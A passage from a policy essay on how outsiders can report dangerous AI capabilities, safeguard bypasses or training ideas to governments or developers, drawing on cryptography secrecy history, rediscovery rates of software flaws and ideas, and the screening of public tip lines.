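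A report from the public is also guaranteed less attention than one from a developer. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must review these reports, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. The reporting provisions don't entitle members of the public to a reply.

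Confidentiality has limits too. The law exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public records requests, but it is less clear that the exemption covers a report about something that turns out not to be such an incident. The office and the state's attorney general may also send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to public safety and national security. An outsider who reports to California to avoid the federal government therefore can't be sure that the state won't pass the report on to it.

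### Brussels, London and Washington

The European Union has a better legal test, but it is harder for an outsider to use. Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at European level, even if nobody has been hurt. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office can then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and, if necessary, have the Commission require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

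The chatbot that found a security flaw in a router might well qualify for an alert if it could do the same for thousands of devices. A training idea would not qualify, because an alert has to concern a model. Only the panel can issue an alert, so an outsider would have to persuade one of its members to raise the matter. Members must publish declarations of their interests, so an outsider can find out who they are, and the Act requires them to keep what they learn confidential. Writing to one of them is reasonable to try, though they have no duty to answer.

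In November 2025 the AI Office also launched an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can report anonymously and in any official EU language, and staff can send them follow-up questions without learning their identity. The Commission built the tool mainly for people with a professional connection to a developer, and the EU's whistleblower law protects people who learned about a breach through their work. An outsider would have to present a dangerous capability as a breach, for instance by arguing that the developer had failed to assess an obvious risk, but often the developer will have broken no rule.

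The British government has expertise in dangerous AI capabilities but no obvious way for outsiders to report them. The AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests leading models under agreements with their developers, but does not appear to offer the public a form for reporting dangerous capabilities. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes reports of security holes in British government websites when the finder cannot reach the owner, checks them and passes them on. Both bodies have encouraged developers to run their own programmes for safeguard bypasses, in which outsiders report to the developer rather than to the government.

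The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is the US body with the most relevant knowledge. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as the government's main point of contact for industry on testing and joint research. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites AI experts to apply for jobs, guest research posts and collaborations. A researcher could use that invitation to start a conversation, but CAISI does not seem to have a public inbox for warnings. CISA's VINCE-NT platform accepts reports from outsiders, mainly about software flaws. The FBI, whose field offices have coordinators for weapons of mass destruction, is the right recipient for a finding about a weapon that somebody may be about to use.

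None of these bodies invites outsiders to submit untested ideas for making AI more capable. Officials may have left this out on purpose, since it is unclear what they would do with such ideas.

### When cryptographers sent their papers to the NSA

But the US government has asked researchers for dangerous ideas before. In the 1970s, university researchers began discovering strong new methods of encryption, a field that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had nearly monopolised. In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned the organisers of an academic conference that presenting such work might violate arms export rules. MIT then stopped mailing out the paper on RSA, now one of the best-known encryption methods, while its lawyers considered the question.

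Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, wanted to see cryptography papers before publication. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send the NSA their manuscripts, and the agency would ask for any changes it wanted and explain them as far as it could. Authors who disagreed could take the matter to a small advisory committee with members from inside and outside government. The committee could not stop publication. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraint would damage the field.

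Many researchers took part, and the NSA objected to few papers. It was less successful when it did object. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its employee Ralph Merkle on new encryption methods. Copies had already gone out for comment, and John Gilmore, a programmer who opposed the NSA's influence, obtained one and posted it on the internet.

The scheme had two advantages that an AI version would lack. The first was expertise, since the NSA employed some of the world's best cryptographers and could usually tell whether a result mattered. In AI, most of the people who can judge a training method work for the companies that would profit from it. The second was that the NSA rarely had to do anything with a harmless paper except allow it to go ahead. But the scheme also gave the NSA an early look at other researchers' work, and an agency that breaks codes has an obvious use for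 a new attack. A government that wants stronger AI would have a similar interest in a new training method.

### Patents under secrecy orders

American law also lets the government impose secrecy on inventors. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office screens applications and shows defence agencies any that might harm national security if published. If an agency concludes that publication would do so, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who breaks it can lose the right to a patent and faces up to two years in prison. Inventors under an order can claim compensation for the damage it causes and for the government's use of the invention.

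More than 6,000 of these orders have been in force in recent years, up from about 5,000 in 2008. Most have accumulated over decades. The patent office receives around 600,000 applications a year and issues about a hundred new orders, roughly one for every 6,000 applications. It screens applications at a scale that no AI channel has attempted, but it can do so only because applicants describe their inventions in a standard form, pay a fee and want a patent.

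The office has sometimes imposed these orders by mistake. In 1978 it imposed one on Davida's own application for an encryption device, then withdrew it about two months later after public protests. In 1987, at the Army's request, it imposed one on an application by Adi Shamir and two colleagues in Israel. They had invented a way for people to prove their identity without revealing any secret, and had already presented it at conferences. The order would have required them to warn everyone who knew about the work, which was impossible, and officials soon cancelled it.

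A patent application is a poor way to report a dangerous training method. If officials see no military importance in the method, the patent office normally publishes the application after 18 months. If they do, the inventor must keep it secret, but the government can still use it. In either case, the inventor doesn't find out whether the method is dangerous.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

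The best recent example of reporting to a government came from two AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, their researchers separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when" (Anthropic, 2026). They restricted access to the findings, did not publish their methods, and did not say exactly when they made the discoveries.

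The public had learned of the matter three days earlier. On December 2, the NSA (2026) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed. It called the discoveries, together with the prospect of quantum computers, a "significant threat". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly supported the faster move, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

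The two official messages could both be true, since a threat can be significant without being immediate. Many people found them hard to reconcile, though, because the agencies did not name the affected algorithms. In its technical guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of them widely used for websites and cryptocurrencies, without saying that anyone had broken them. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA also suggested a larger version of RSA as a stopgap.

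It was also unclear on December 2 whether the agencies were talking about a different discovery, a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind some of the newer standards. Anthropic had published it on November 30, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the government. Experts said in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly. Bitcoin's price plunged and cybersecurity shares rose. By Saturday an official was assuring reporters that "the world is not ending" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

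Despite the confusion, this problem suited a government. No single company could fix it, because the vulnerable encryption is built into thousands of manufacturers' products, including some hardware that owners may have to replace. The government had already set deadlines between 2030 and 2035 for its agencies to move to the newer standards, so it had a remedy and mainly needed to speed it up.

Even without the technical details, the warning helped attackers, because every hostile codebreaker now knows that there is something to find. The companies and the agencies evidently judged that giving defenders more time mattered more. That seems right for encryption, because intelligence services already store intercepted messages in the hope of reading them later, so each month of delay exposes more secrets.

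An outsider would have had a much harder time being believed. Anthropic and OpenAI had government contacts, famous names and models that could reproduce the result. If a retired mathematician had emailed the same weakness to the NSA's press office, the message might have looked like dozens of other claims to have broken internet security. The episode shows how well a government can respond once it believes a report, but gives little evidence of how a stranger could convince it.

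### Leaks and offensive use

The NSA has also kept dangerous discoveries to itself. For more than five years it used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to break into computers and didn't tell Microsoft about the flaw. It warned the company only after learning that someone had stolen EternalBlue, its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England.

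This case matters to anyone thinking of reporting a dangerous capability to a government, because the government both exploited the secret and failed to protect it. The usual reply is that the United States now has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies decide together whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying. According to the government's first public figures, it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. The figures did not include the number it kept, so outsiders cannot tell what share of flaws it discloses.

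For a bypass or a capability finding, reporting to the developer first reduces this risk, because an agency has less to gain by staying quiet once the developer is working on a fix. The reporter can also approach a civilian body such as CISA instead of an intelligence agency, although CISA may share what it receives.

These precautions offer much less protection for a training idea. Officials would have no fix to wait for, and the US administration has made American leadership in AI a central aim. Caputo and colleagues quoted Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, describing cooperation with the leading companies as essential to commercial leadership and national security. An official who received a method for halving the cost of training might sincerely believe it was responsible to pass it to those companies before a rival country found it. A government has the same reason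 as a developer to use the idea, even without a product to sell, and it can classify the result so that the inventor never learns what happened.

This objection is weaker if the inventor expects a hostile state to find the method soon. A government could then use the warning to plan for cheaper and more widespread AI, even if it also used the method. The inventor would need good grounds for that expectation, but few outsiders know what foreign laboratories are working on.

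### Chilled research

Government interest can discourage research even when officials have no power to forbid it. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, that it would not fund part of his next project because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. Adleman refused the NSA's money, fearing that the agency would control what he could publish. The foundation eventually funded the work, but other researchers had good reason to wonder whether cryptography was a safe career.

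In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The argument is persuasive for encryption, where researchers make systems safer by trying to break them, and it also applies well to testing AI models. Fear of a visit from the authorities may stop a hobbyist from looking for dangerous capabilities, but it will not stop a criminal. The argument is less convincing for training methods, because a discovery there does not usually help anyone repair a weakness.

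People's willingness to report also depends on how officials behave. The voluntary review of cryptography papers left authors free to publish and gave them someone to appeal to, which is probably why so many took part. An inventor who asks officials for advice and gets a secrecy order will tell other inventors not to ask.

### When the report itself may be secret

Some reports are legally risky to send. American law treats certain information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if the person who worked it out never saw a classified document. In 1979 the government used this law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had put together from public sources and interviews. Officials dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

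An AI model could put an outsider in the same position by working out something that the government considers a nuclear secret. The most serious offences require an intent to harm the United States or reason to believe that the information will be used that way, so a person who reports in good faith to a federal agency is unlikely to be prosecuted. But the 2024 proposal noted that the use of AI raises new legal questions. An ordinary web form is also unsuitable for such material, and officials might have to seize the reporter's computer to remove the material from it.

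The safest first message names the model and the general subject, says that the model's answers may contain classified information, and asks how to hand them over. It should not include the answers. The outsider should also stop asking the model for more, since each new answer adds to the legal risk, and should talk to a lawyer before showing the material to anyone else, including the developer.

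People outside the United States also have to decide which governments to tell. An Indian researcher who finds a dangerous capability in an American model could tell the Indian government, which can protect Indian hospitals but has little power over the developer. The researcher could also tell the American government, which has that power but owes the researcher less protection. For a capability finding, it may be best to tell the developer first and then both governments. Telling more governments about a training idea adds risk, because each one might use it.

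## Whether outsiders find things that matter, and how long they stay secret

A confidential channel is worth running only if outsiders sometimes know something important that the AI companies don't, and keeping it secret gains useful time. Outsiders made at least three well-known AI discoveries in public, so we can see who took them up and make an informed guess about what secrecy would have changed.

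### Step-by-step prompting

In July 2020, some players of the text adventure game AI Dungeon were using a version that ran on OpenAI's new model GPT-3. The model got most multiplication problems wrong, but players could get correct answers by writing a scene in which a character worked through the problem step by step. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, credits the discovery to these players and other early users of GPT-3, and says enthusiasts discussed it widely.

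Gwern explains the effect with arithmetic. In a long calculation, one wrong step spoils everything after it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve a five-step problem about 59% of the time (0.9^5), but at 99% per step it will succeed about 95% of the time. Writing out the steps makes each one easier to get right. Gwern guesses that a model might need to be more than ten times as large to get the same improvement from size alone.

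An early LessWrong post, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, described a discovery that was easy to dismiss. The author got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by splitting the job into small parts, but had almost given up several times while looking for the right prompts. A reader who tried the method got a useless answer. An employee who received a report like this might have tested it once, failed to reproduce the result and set the report aside.

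In January 2022, Google researchers published the best-known paper on the method, which they called chain-of-thought prompting. Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that this was 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. By 2023, developers were routinely training models on worked reasoning, which greatly improved the models' abilities.

People disagree about whether the delay mattered. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argued that AI had progressed much more slowly because only a few people knew about the trick. One critic replied that laboratory staff had discussed it many times, that it was an obvious thing to try on mathematics, and that it became popular when models became good enough to use it. The critic's explanation seems better. According to Gwern, the trick appeared to work only in models with more than about 80 billion parameters (the adjustable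 numbers inside a model), and in 2020 very few people outside OpenAI could train one that large.

If the players had kept quiet, somebody else would almost certainly have found the trick by 2022, because several groups did. But developers need to hear when a model is more capable than their own tests showed, as GPT-3 was, and the players' silence would have withheld that information. Matuschak takes GPT-3's case as a sign that testing before release may never be fully reliable.

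### Longer context

Meta's first LLaMA models, popular with hobbyists in 2023, could take in only 2,048 tokens of text at once, or roughly 1,500 words. That June, a hobbyist known as kaiokendev published a blog post describing a way to raise this limit to about 8,000 tokens by changing how the model tracks the position of each word. Within days, Meta's researchers published the same basic method, and wrote that they had heard about the blog post just before releasing their paper.

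At the end of the month, Bowen Peng, posting on Reddit as bloc97, shared a better version that needed a small code change and no extra training. Peng and three colleagues developed it into a method called YaRN. The Chinese company DeepSeek used YaRN in its V3 model in 2024, and OpenAI used it in the models it released for free download in 2025.

If kaiokendev had said nothing, the idea would have stayed secret for a few more days at most. Peng's improvement might have stayed secret a little longer, but in August 2023 Meta released a code-writing model whose context it had extended by adjusting the same setting. Meta's researchers may have read the Reddit post or worked it out themselves.

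### Muon

Muon, a method for training models with less compute, comes closest to the capability ideas that worry people. It is an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training examples. Keller Jordan developed it with several collaborators in autumn 2024, largely through a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and described it on his personal blog that December. Muon had cut the contest's record time by about a quarter, but Jordan did not know whether it would work on large models.

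In February 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon, with two adjustments, needed about 52% of the computing that the standard optimiser used to reach the same performance. Moonshot then used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford University found a smaller benefit when they tuned the standard optimiser more carefully. In their tests, the advantage of Muon and similar methods shrank from 1.4 times on small models to 1.1 times on a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

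Secrecy might have made more difference here. Another group had proposed a method closely related to Muon in 2022, but few people had noticed, so the idea could easily have stayed obscure for another year or two. Jordan's contest results drew attention to it because anyone could rerun his code. If he had told only OpenAI, which he joined soon afterwards, Moonshot might have spent much more on its next model. However, OpenAI and its main rivals rarely publish how they train their best models, so outsiders cannot tell whether one of them already had something as good.

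### The ideas that failed

These three cases show that outsiders can find methods that large companies adopt, but not how often this happens, because nobody tracks the Reddit posts that led nowhere. Professionals also fail often. According to Jordan, the research literature on optimisers is full of methods that were claimed to beat the standard one but that nobody adopted.

The list also leaves out any discovery that its finder kept secret. None of the three discoveries caused an obvious disaster when it became public. They are evidence that outsiders sometimes have valuable capability ideas, but not that outsiders often have ideas too dangerous to publish.

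### A simple model of secrecy

How much time silence gains depends on how soon somebody else finds the same thing. Suppose that other people find it at an average rate of λ per month. In a very short time *dt*, the chance that someone finds it is λ*dt*, so the chance that it is still unknown to others falls by that fraction of its current value. After *t* months, that chance is

e^(−λ*t*).

The average wait for the next finder is 1/λ months.

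| Rate λ | Average wait | Unknown after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per month | 100 months | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| 0.1 per month | 10 months | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| 0.5 per month | 2 months | 61% | 22% | 5% |

The rates at which independent groups would find an idea add up. If five companies would each find it at a rate of 0.02 per month, the total rate is 0.1 per month. If AI tools make each company five times as fast, the total rises to 0.5, and the chance that the idea stays secret for six months falls from 55% to 5%.

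Other people who find the same idea may also keep it quiet. If each finder independently publishes with probability *p*, the chance that nobody else has published after *t* months is e^(−λ*pt*). At λ = 0.5, with one finder in five publishing, that chance is still 55% after six months, even though three other people will, on average, have found the idea by then. If none of them has published, the first inventor might wrongly conclude that nobody else has it.

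### How quickly people rediscover software flaws

Nobody has measured λ for capability ideas, but two studies from 2017 measured something similar for software flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw, which a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The software makers had not released fixes for the flaws when the group found them. Other people discovered and disclosed about 5.8% of the flaws in a typical year, and 0.87% over 90 days. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average.

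These figures correspond to a λ of about 0.01 per month or less, so at that time, if someone kept a flaw secret for six months, usually no one else would have found it. The constant-rate model fits the lifetimes fairly well. With an average of 6.9 years, it predicts that a quarter of the exploits would be dead after two years and a quarter would last more than 9.6 years. The observed figures were 1.5 and 9.5 years.

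But the data probably understate rediscovery. Ablon and Bogart could count a flaw as rediscovered only if someone else had made it public, and an intelligence agency that found the same flaw would have kept it secret. Their data also came from a single group, and a group whose secrets leaked quickly might have been less willing to share its records. Exploits that the group had bought from other people lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because others besides the sellers knew about them.

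Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often different people reported the same serious flaw to a software maker. Of 2,679 flaws, 12.7% had at least one duplicate report. The share was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser and 21.9% for its Android phone software. In one case, 11 more reports followed the first. These figures too may be underestimates, since people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is available, and some projects kept poor records. For example, two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, within days of each other after it had been in the code for years. The project's list credits only one team.

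More than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. For Android, 13.9% of flaws had a duplicate after one month and 21.9% after a year. The monthly rediscovery rate, λ, was therefore about 0.15 in the first month and less than 0.01 in the months that followed, so it clearly wasn't constant. People find the easy flaws quickly, leaving the hard ones. They may also be looking in the same place at the same time, after a new feature or a conference talk draws attention to it.

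The same is probably true of capability ideas. Suppose half of them have a λ of 0.5 and the other half a λ of 0.02. After six months, about 47% would still be unknown to others, and nearly all of those would have the lower λ. An inventor who has seen no sign of an idea elsewhere for six months therefore has some reason to expect it to stay secret for longer, although others may have found it and kept quiet. A coordinator that reviews its files every few months could use this pattern to decide which cases still need protection.

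### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

For flaws it reports from January 2027 onward, Anthropic is cutting its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 or 45, which suggests that the 2017 figures are out of date. If a software maker does not reply, Anthropic will aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45. The window remains seven days for flaws that attackers are already using.

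Anthropic's first reason is that AI can now help write patches, so fixes should take less time. Its second is that when one model can find a flaw, someone running another model is increasingly likely to find it too, so the flaw is less likely to stay secret for 90 days. The company says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no figure. In the simple model, if λ has tripled, a 30-day window now carries the same risk of rediscovery as a 90-day window did before. At the 2017 rates, the risk over 90 days would have been only about 3%, so Anthropic presumably thinks that λ has far more than tripled.

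Anthropic could help settle this by publishing more data. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by November 2. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% as real. Other people had already reported some of the confirmed flaws, but the dashboard does not give the number, which is needed to measure rediscovery.

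The same dashboard gives little support to the claim that fixes are getting faster. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, which to its knowledge had patched 629, or about 12%. Many of the reports were recent, so that share should rise. But volunteers maintain much of this software, and they receive reports from many other people. In a security mailing list exchange with Walton (2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*), Jeremy Stanley described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using AI. Some serious flaws have already gone unfixed past a 90-day deadline, three times as long as the new 30-day one (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*).

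The shorter deadline is risky because, if the maintainers cannot keep up, Anthropic will publish some flaws before there are patches, and attackers will read about them. The deadline is still sensible if attackers with similar models would have found most of those flaws anyway, because publication at least lets users switch off the vulnerable feature. Anthropic makes exceptions for critical infrastructure and other software that is slow to fix, where early publication would do the most harm.

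### When AI produces the idea

AI systems can now produce research ideas, which makes it more likely that two people will have the same idea at once. On July 23, 2026, Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai posted a proof of a result in quantum cryptography, and Seyoon Ragavan posted a proof of the same result 3 hours and 18 minutes later, according to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*. Both papers credited the same OpenAI model with the central idea. Scientific American reported that the model was newly released, and that Sahai and Ragavan had heard the question at the same institute earlier that month.

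An outsider who gets an idea by asking a commercial model should expect other people to get it the same way. λ then depends mainly on how many people think to ask the same question. It can also rise suddenly when a company releases a model that can answer a question earlier models could not, so an idea that has stayed secret for a year may not stay secret after the next release.

Four months later, on November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released their own AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, which means that some polynomials can't be calculated efficiently. The problem is related to P versus NP and had been open since the 1970s. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reported that the releases came about four hours apart and that the proofs shared some ideas but differed in key steps. The short gap is little evidence of when each company found its proof, since either could have held one back and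 then hurried to publish. But both companies knew the answer for some period before the public saw either proof. The same was true of the encryption weaknesses that they disclosed to the US government before December.

Even a rumour can speed up rediscovery. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI began its successful attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem after its researchers heard that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set in mathematics. They then ran a new model on the remaining problems, at a cost of millions of dollars. The AI commentator Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that once people knew which problems Astra had solved, they found that other models could solve some of them too, even without hints, because often people had just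 not known which question to ask.

The danger is probably smaller for capability ideas than for famous mathematical problems, where everyone knows the question and a computer can check the answer. An unusual training method may answer a question that nobody has thought to ask, and testing it takes experiments. But AI agents can now run those experiments, and AI companies have a strong incentive to use thousands of agents to look for cheaper ways to train a model. λ is likely to be high for an obvious improvement to a standard method and much lower for an unusual idea.

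### What this means for silence, embargoes and publication

Silence still makes sense for an odd idea that came from the inventor's own specialist knowledge. At λ = 0.1, six months of silence keeps the idea from everyone else for an average of four and a half months. At λ = 0.5, the average is less than two months. That delay may still be worthwhile, since the inventor loses little by staying silent, but elaborate secrecy would be a mistake for an idea that any chatbot subscriber could get by asking.

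A high λ does not by itself justify publishing. Conjecture rejected the argument that advancing AI does little harm if others would soon do the same work, and many small accelerations could add up to a large one. If someone finds a cheaper training method, the few months before it spreads could be useful to the people preparing for more powerful AI, as long as someone has told them the method is coming.

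For capability findings, faster rediscovery is a reason to warn defenders sooner. Suppose hospitals need six months to prepare for a model that can forge medical records. At λ = 0.5, there is only a 5% chance that nobody else will discover the capability before the hospitals are ready, so waiting for a complete remedy before telling them would be foolish. The developer should restrict the model in the first few days, and the hospitals should receive a confidential warning at about the same time.

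Embargoes on safeguard bypasses can be even shorter if the developer can block the technique within weeks. Keeping the bypass secret for another ninety days after that protects the developer's reputation more than its users, unless it also works on other companies' models.

The people who run a channel also have to work faster. If a coordinator takes two months to answer a sender's first email, at λ = 0.5 there is a 63% chance that somebody else will have made the discovery before the sender hears back.

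## Sorting real warnings from false alarms

A channel's staff can answer within days only if they can set most reports aside after a quick look. How many real warnings they miss this way depends on how well they judge reports and on the *base rate*, the share of incoming reports that are real.

Suppose a channel receives 10,000 reports in a year and 5 of them are real. A reader looks at each one briefly, passing 90% of the real reports and 5% of the false ones. That leaves about 4.5 real reports in a pile of 504, so a report that has passed still has less than a 1% chance of being real. If other readers, equally good, then judge the survivors independently, the pile shrinks like this:

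| Screens passed | Real reports left | False reports left | Chance that a remaining report is real | Real reports lost at this screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9,995 | 0.05% | |
| One | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| Two | 4.05 | 25 | 14% | 0.45 |
| Three | 3.6 | 1.2 | 74% | 0.4 |

Each screen multiplies the odds that a report is real by 0.9/0.05, or 18. The odds start at 1 to 1,999 and rise to about 1 to 111, then 1 to 6, then 3 to 1. Together, the three screens also reject about 1.4 of the 5 real reports, more than a quarter. A fourth screen would reject another 0.4 and remove only one false alarm, so it makes more sense to investigate all five remaining reports properly.

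The work is manageable if reviewers start with a quick screen. Spending five minutes on each of 10,000 reports takes 833 hours, an hour on each of the 504 that pass takes 504 hours, and a working day on each of the 29 that remain after that takes 232 hours. The total is about one full-time job. Spending a day on every report would take more than 40 people.

Reports can be worth reading even when few of them are real warnings. If catching a real warning is worth $1 million to the public, which seems low for a dangerous AI capability, reading a report with a 1 in 2,000 chance of being real is worth $500 of somebody's time. A channel that can spend only five minutes on each report has too few readers, and stricter screening will not fix the shortage.

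### Readers who make the same mistakes

These figures depend heavily on the readers making independent errors. Suppose that 1% of the false reports, about 100 of them, are so well presented that they fool every reader. The first reader still passes 5% of false reports overall, so that reader's error rate doesn't reveal the problem. But after three screens, about 100 false reports remain alongside the 3.6 real ones, and a surviving report has a 3.5% chance of being real instead of 74%.

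Readers can also all miss the same real reports. If all three distrust clumsy English from unknown people, and so miss the same 10% of real reports, the three screens together lose only 0.5 real reports. Independent readers would lose more, but the shared bias makes all the losses fall on one kind of sender, and a second opinion never recovers them.

Second opinions work well when the readers are independent. If either of two readers can pass a report, the chance that both miss a real one is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But about 975 false reports then go through to the next stage instead of 500. A channel would therefore benefit from choosing first readers with different backgrounds and keeping each from seeing the other's verdict.

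### What the public sent to the navy

No AI channel seems to have published what share of the ideas it receives from strangers are dangerous. The closest precedent is probably the wartime boards that governments set up to review inventions from the public. *Naval Consulting Board of the United States*, the official history by Scott (1920), says that the board and the Navy Department received 110,000 ideas during the First World War. Examiners judged about 110 of them good enough for the board's expert committees, and one went into production.

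The National Park Service identifies it as the Ruggles Orientator, a mock pilot's seat mounted on gimbals. It gives a total of only 11,000 ideas, but that must be a mistake, because Scott's breakdown by subject covers about 30,000.

The US Army had much the same experience, with 25 valuable ideas among 25,000. French officials did far better. Of the 35,313 proposals their inventions office received from late 1915, they sent 1,654 to specialists and judged 781, or 2.2%, ready to apply. Scott put this down to France's large standing armies and arms factories, which presumably meant more French inventors knew what a weapon had to do. "Ready to apply" is also an easier standard to meet than "in production".

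Most of the American inventors named a goal without explaining how to reach it. Hundreds proposed nets or plates to protect ships from torpedoes, without considering how much these would slow the ships. Others wanted to stop torpedoes in the water, not knowing that many torpedoes explode when stopped. About three-quarters of those who wrote about aeroplanes did not understand aerodynamics. The same suggestions arrived repeatedly, which made them easy to classify.

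The board tried to improve the suggestions it received by publishing bulletins on the problems it wanted solved. These cut the number of worthless suggestions and slightly raised the quality of the rest. To do much better, the board would have had to teach inventors what the navy already knew, and some of that might have reached the enemy. An AI channel would face the same difficulty. A public list of training ideas that the laboratories have already tried would save its readers a lot of time, but it would also help anyone trying to build a stronger model.

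At first the board explained each rejection, but inventors wrote back to argue. Almost nobody accepted the reasons by letter, so the board stopped giving them. People who came to the office and talked to an examiner were easier to persuade. In the opening example, ten-minute conversations with all 10,000 senders would take 1,667 hours. A channel could instead offer them only to the 504 senders who passed the first screen, which would take 84 hours.

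In the Second World War the United States tried again with the National Inventors Council. It examined 29,300 ideas within about a year, according to Time's *Crackpot Holiday*, including a bomb filled with skunk musk, meant to make an enemy crew too sick to defend their ship. The good ideas were mostly modest. Cavicchi's *The Mystery of the Classified and Missing National Inventors Council (NIC) Files* mentions a long-lasting battery for walkie-talkies and a signalling mirror for shot-down pilots.

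It would be useful to know how many good ideas the Council turned away, but when Cavicchi looked for its files in 2003, they were still classified, two boxes of drawings had gone missing, and officials had destroyed most of the letters from inventors. The First World War figures have a similar gap, since they count the ideas the examiners passed but not the good ones they missed.

If one idea in a thousand were worth a closer look, that would be 10 in 10,000, so the 5 assumed above is not absurdly low. The rate for AI may be higher, because an amateur today can read detailed papers on machine learning and rent a computer to try something. A naval inventor in 1917 had no ship to experiment on and learned about the war from censored newspapers. Capability findings should be worth a closer look more often than ideas, because the finder has at least seen a model do something.

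### Two reports that look the same

Sorting can fail even when the base rate is high. American law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, run by the non-profit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The centre passes the reports to the police. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford University study of the system, draws on interviews with 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors and staff from the platforms and the centre.

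The tip line received 36.2 million reports in 2023, fewer than 300,000 of them from the public. The centre considered 49% of the 2022 reports actionable. The rest lacked information the police would need, or contained a widely shared image that many people had already reported. Between 5% and 7.6% of reports to regional police task forces lead to an arrest, according to different estimates. An arrest is a narrow measure of success, and one officer estimated that 3.8% of reports in his state led to a child being rescued or a blackmailed child getting help.

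Even the lowest of these rates is more than 70 times the rate in the opening example, yet officers still could not tell which reports to investigate. They might receive two reports, each of a named account uploading one illegal image. Investigating one would find nothing useful, while investigating the other would uncover a person who was abusing a child. Even better readers could not have told the two apart, because the reports did not contain the necessary information.

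Platforms could often have supplied the missing information. Many left important fields blank or did not tick the box that marks an image as a probable meme, so police had to open and close the case themselves. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* (2024), some executives did not want to spend engineers' time on the form. The centre was also reluctant to publish advice on writing good reports. A court had ruled that it counts as part of the government, so its instructions might turn a company's voluntary search into an illegal government search.

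Delay made things worse because platforms had to keep the evidence for only 90 days and had often deleted it by the time an officer asked for it. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, found several improvements within months of the study, and Congress extended the retention period to a year.

An AI channel has no such legal obstacle to telling people what to write. It should ask anyone reporting a capability finding how many times they tried the request, how many times it worked, and whether another model or an ordinary search gives the same answer. Without these details, a claim that a model designed a working exploit reads the same whether the model succeeded once in 200 attempts or every time, and those two cases deserve very different responses.

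### The flood of software reports

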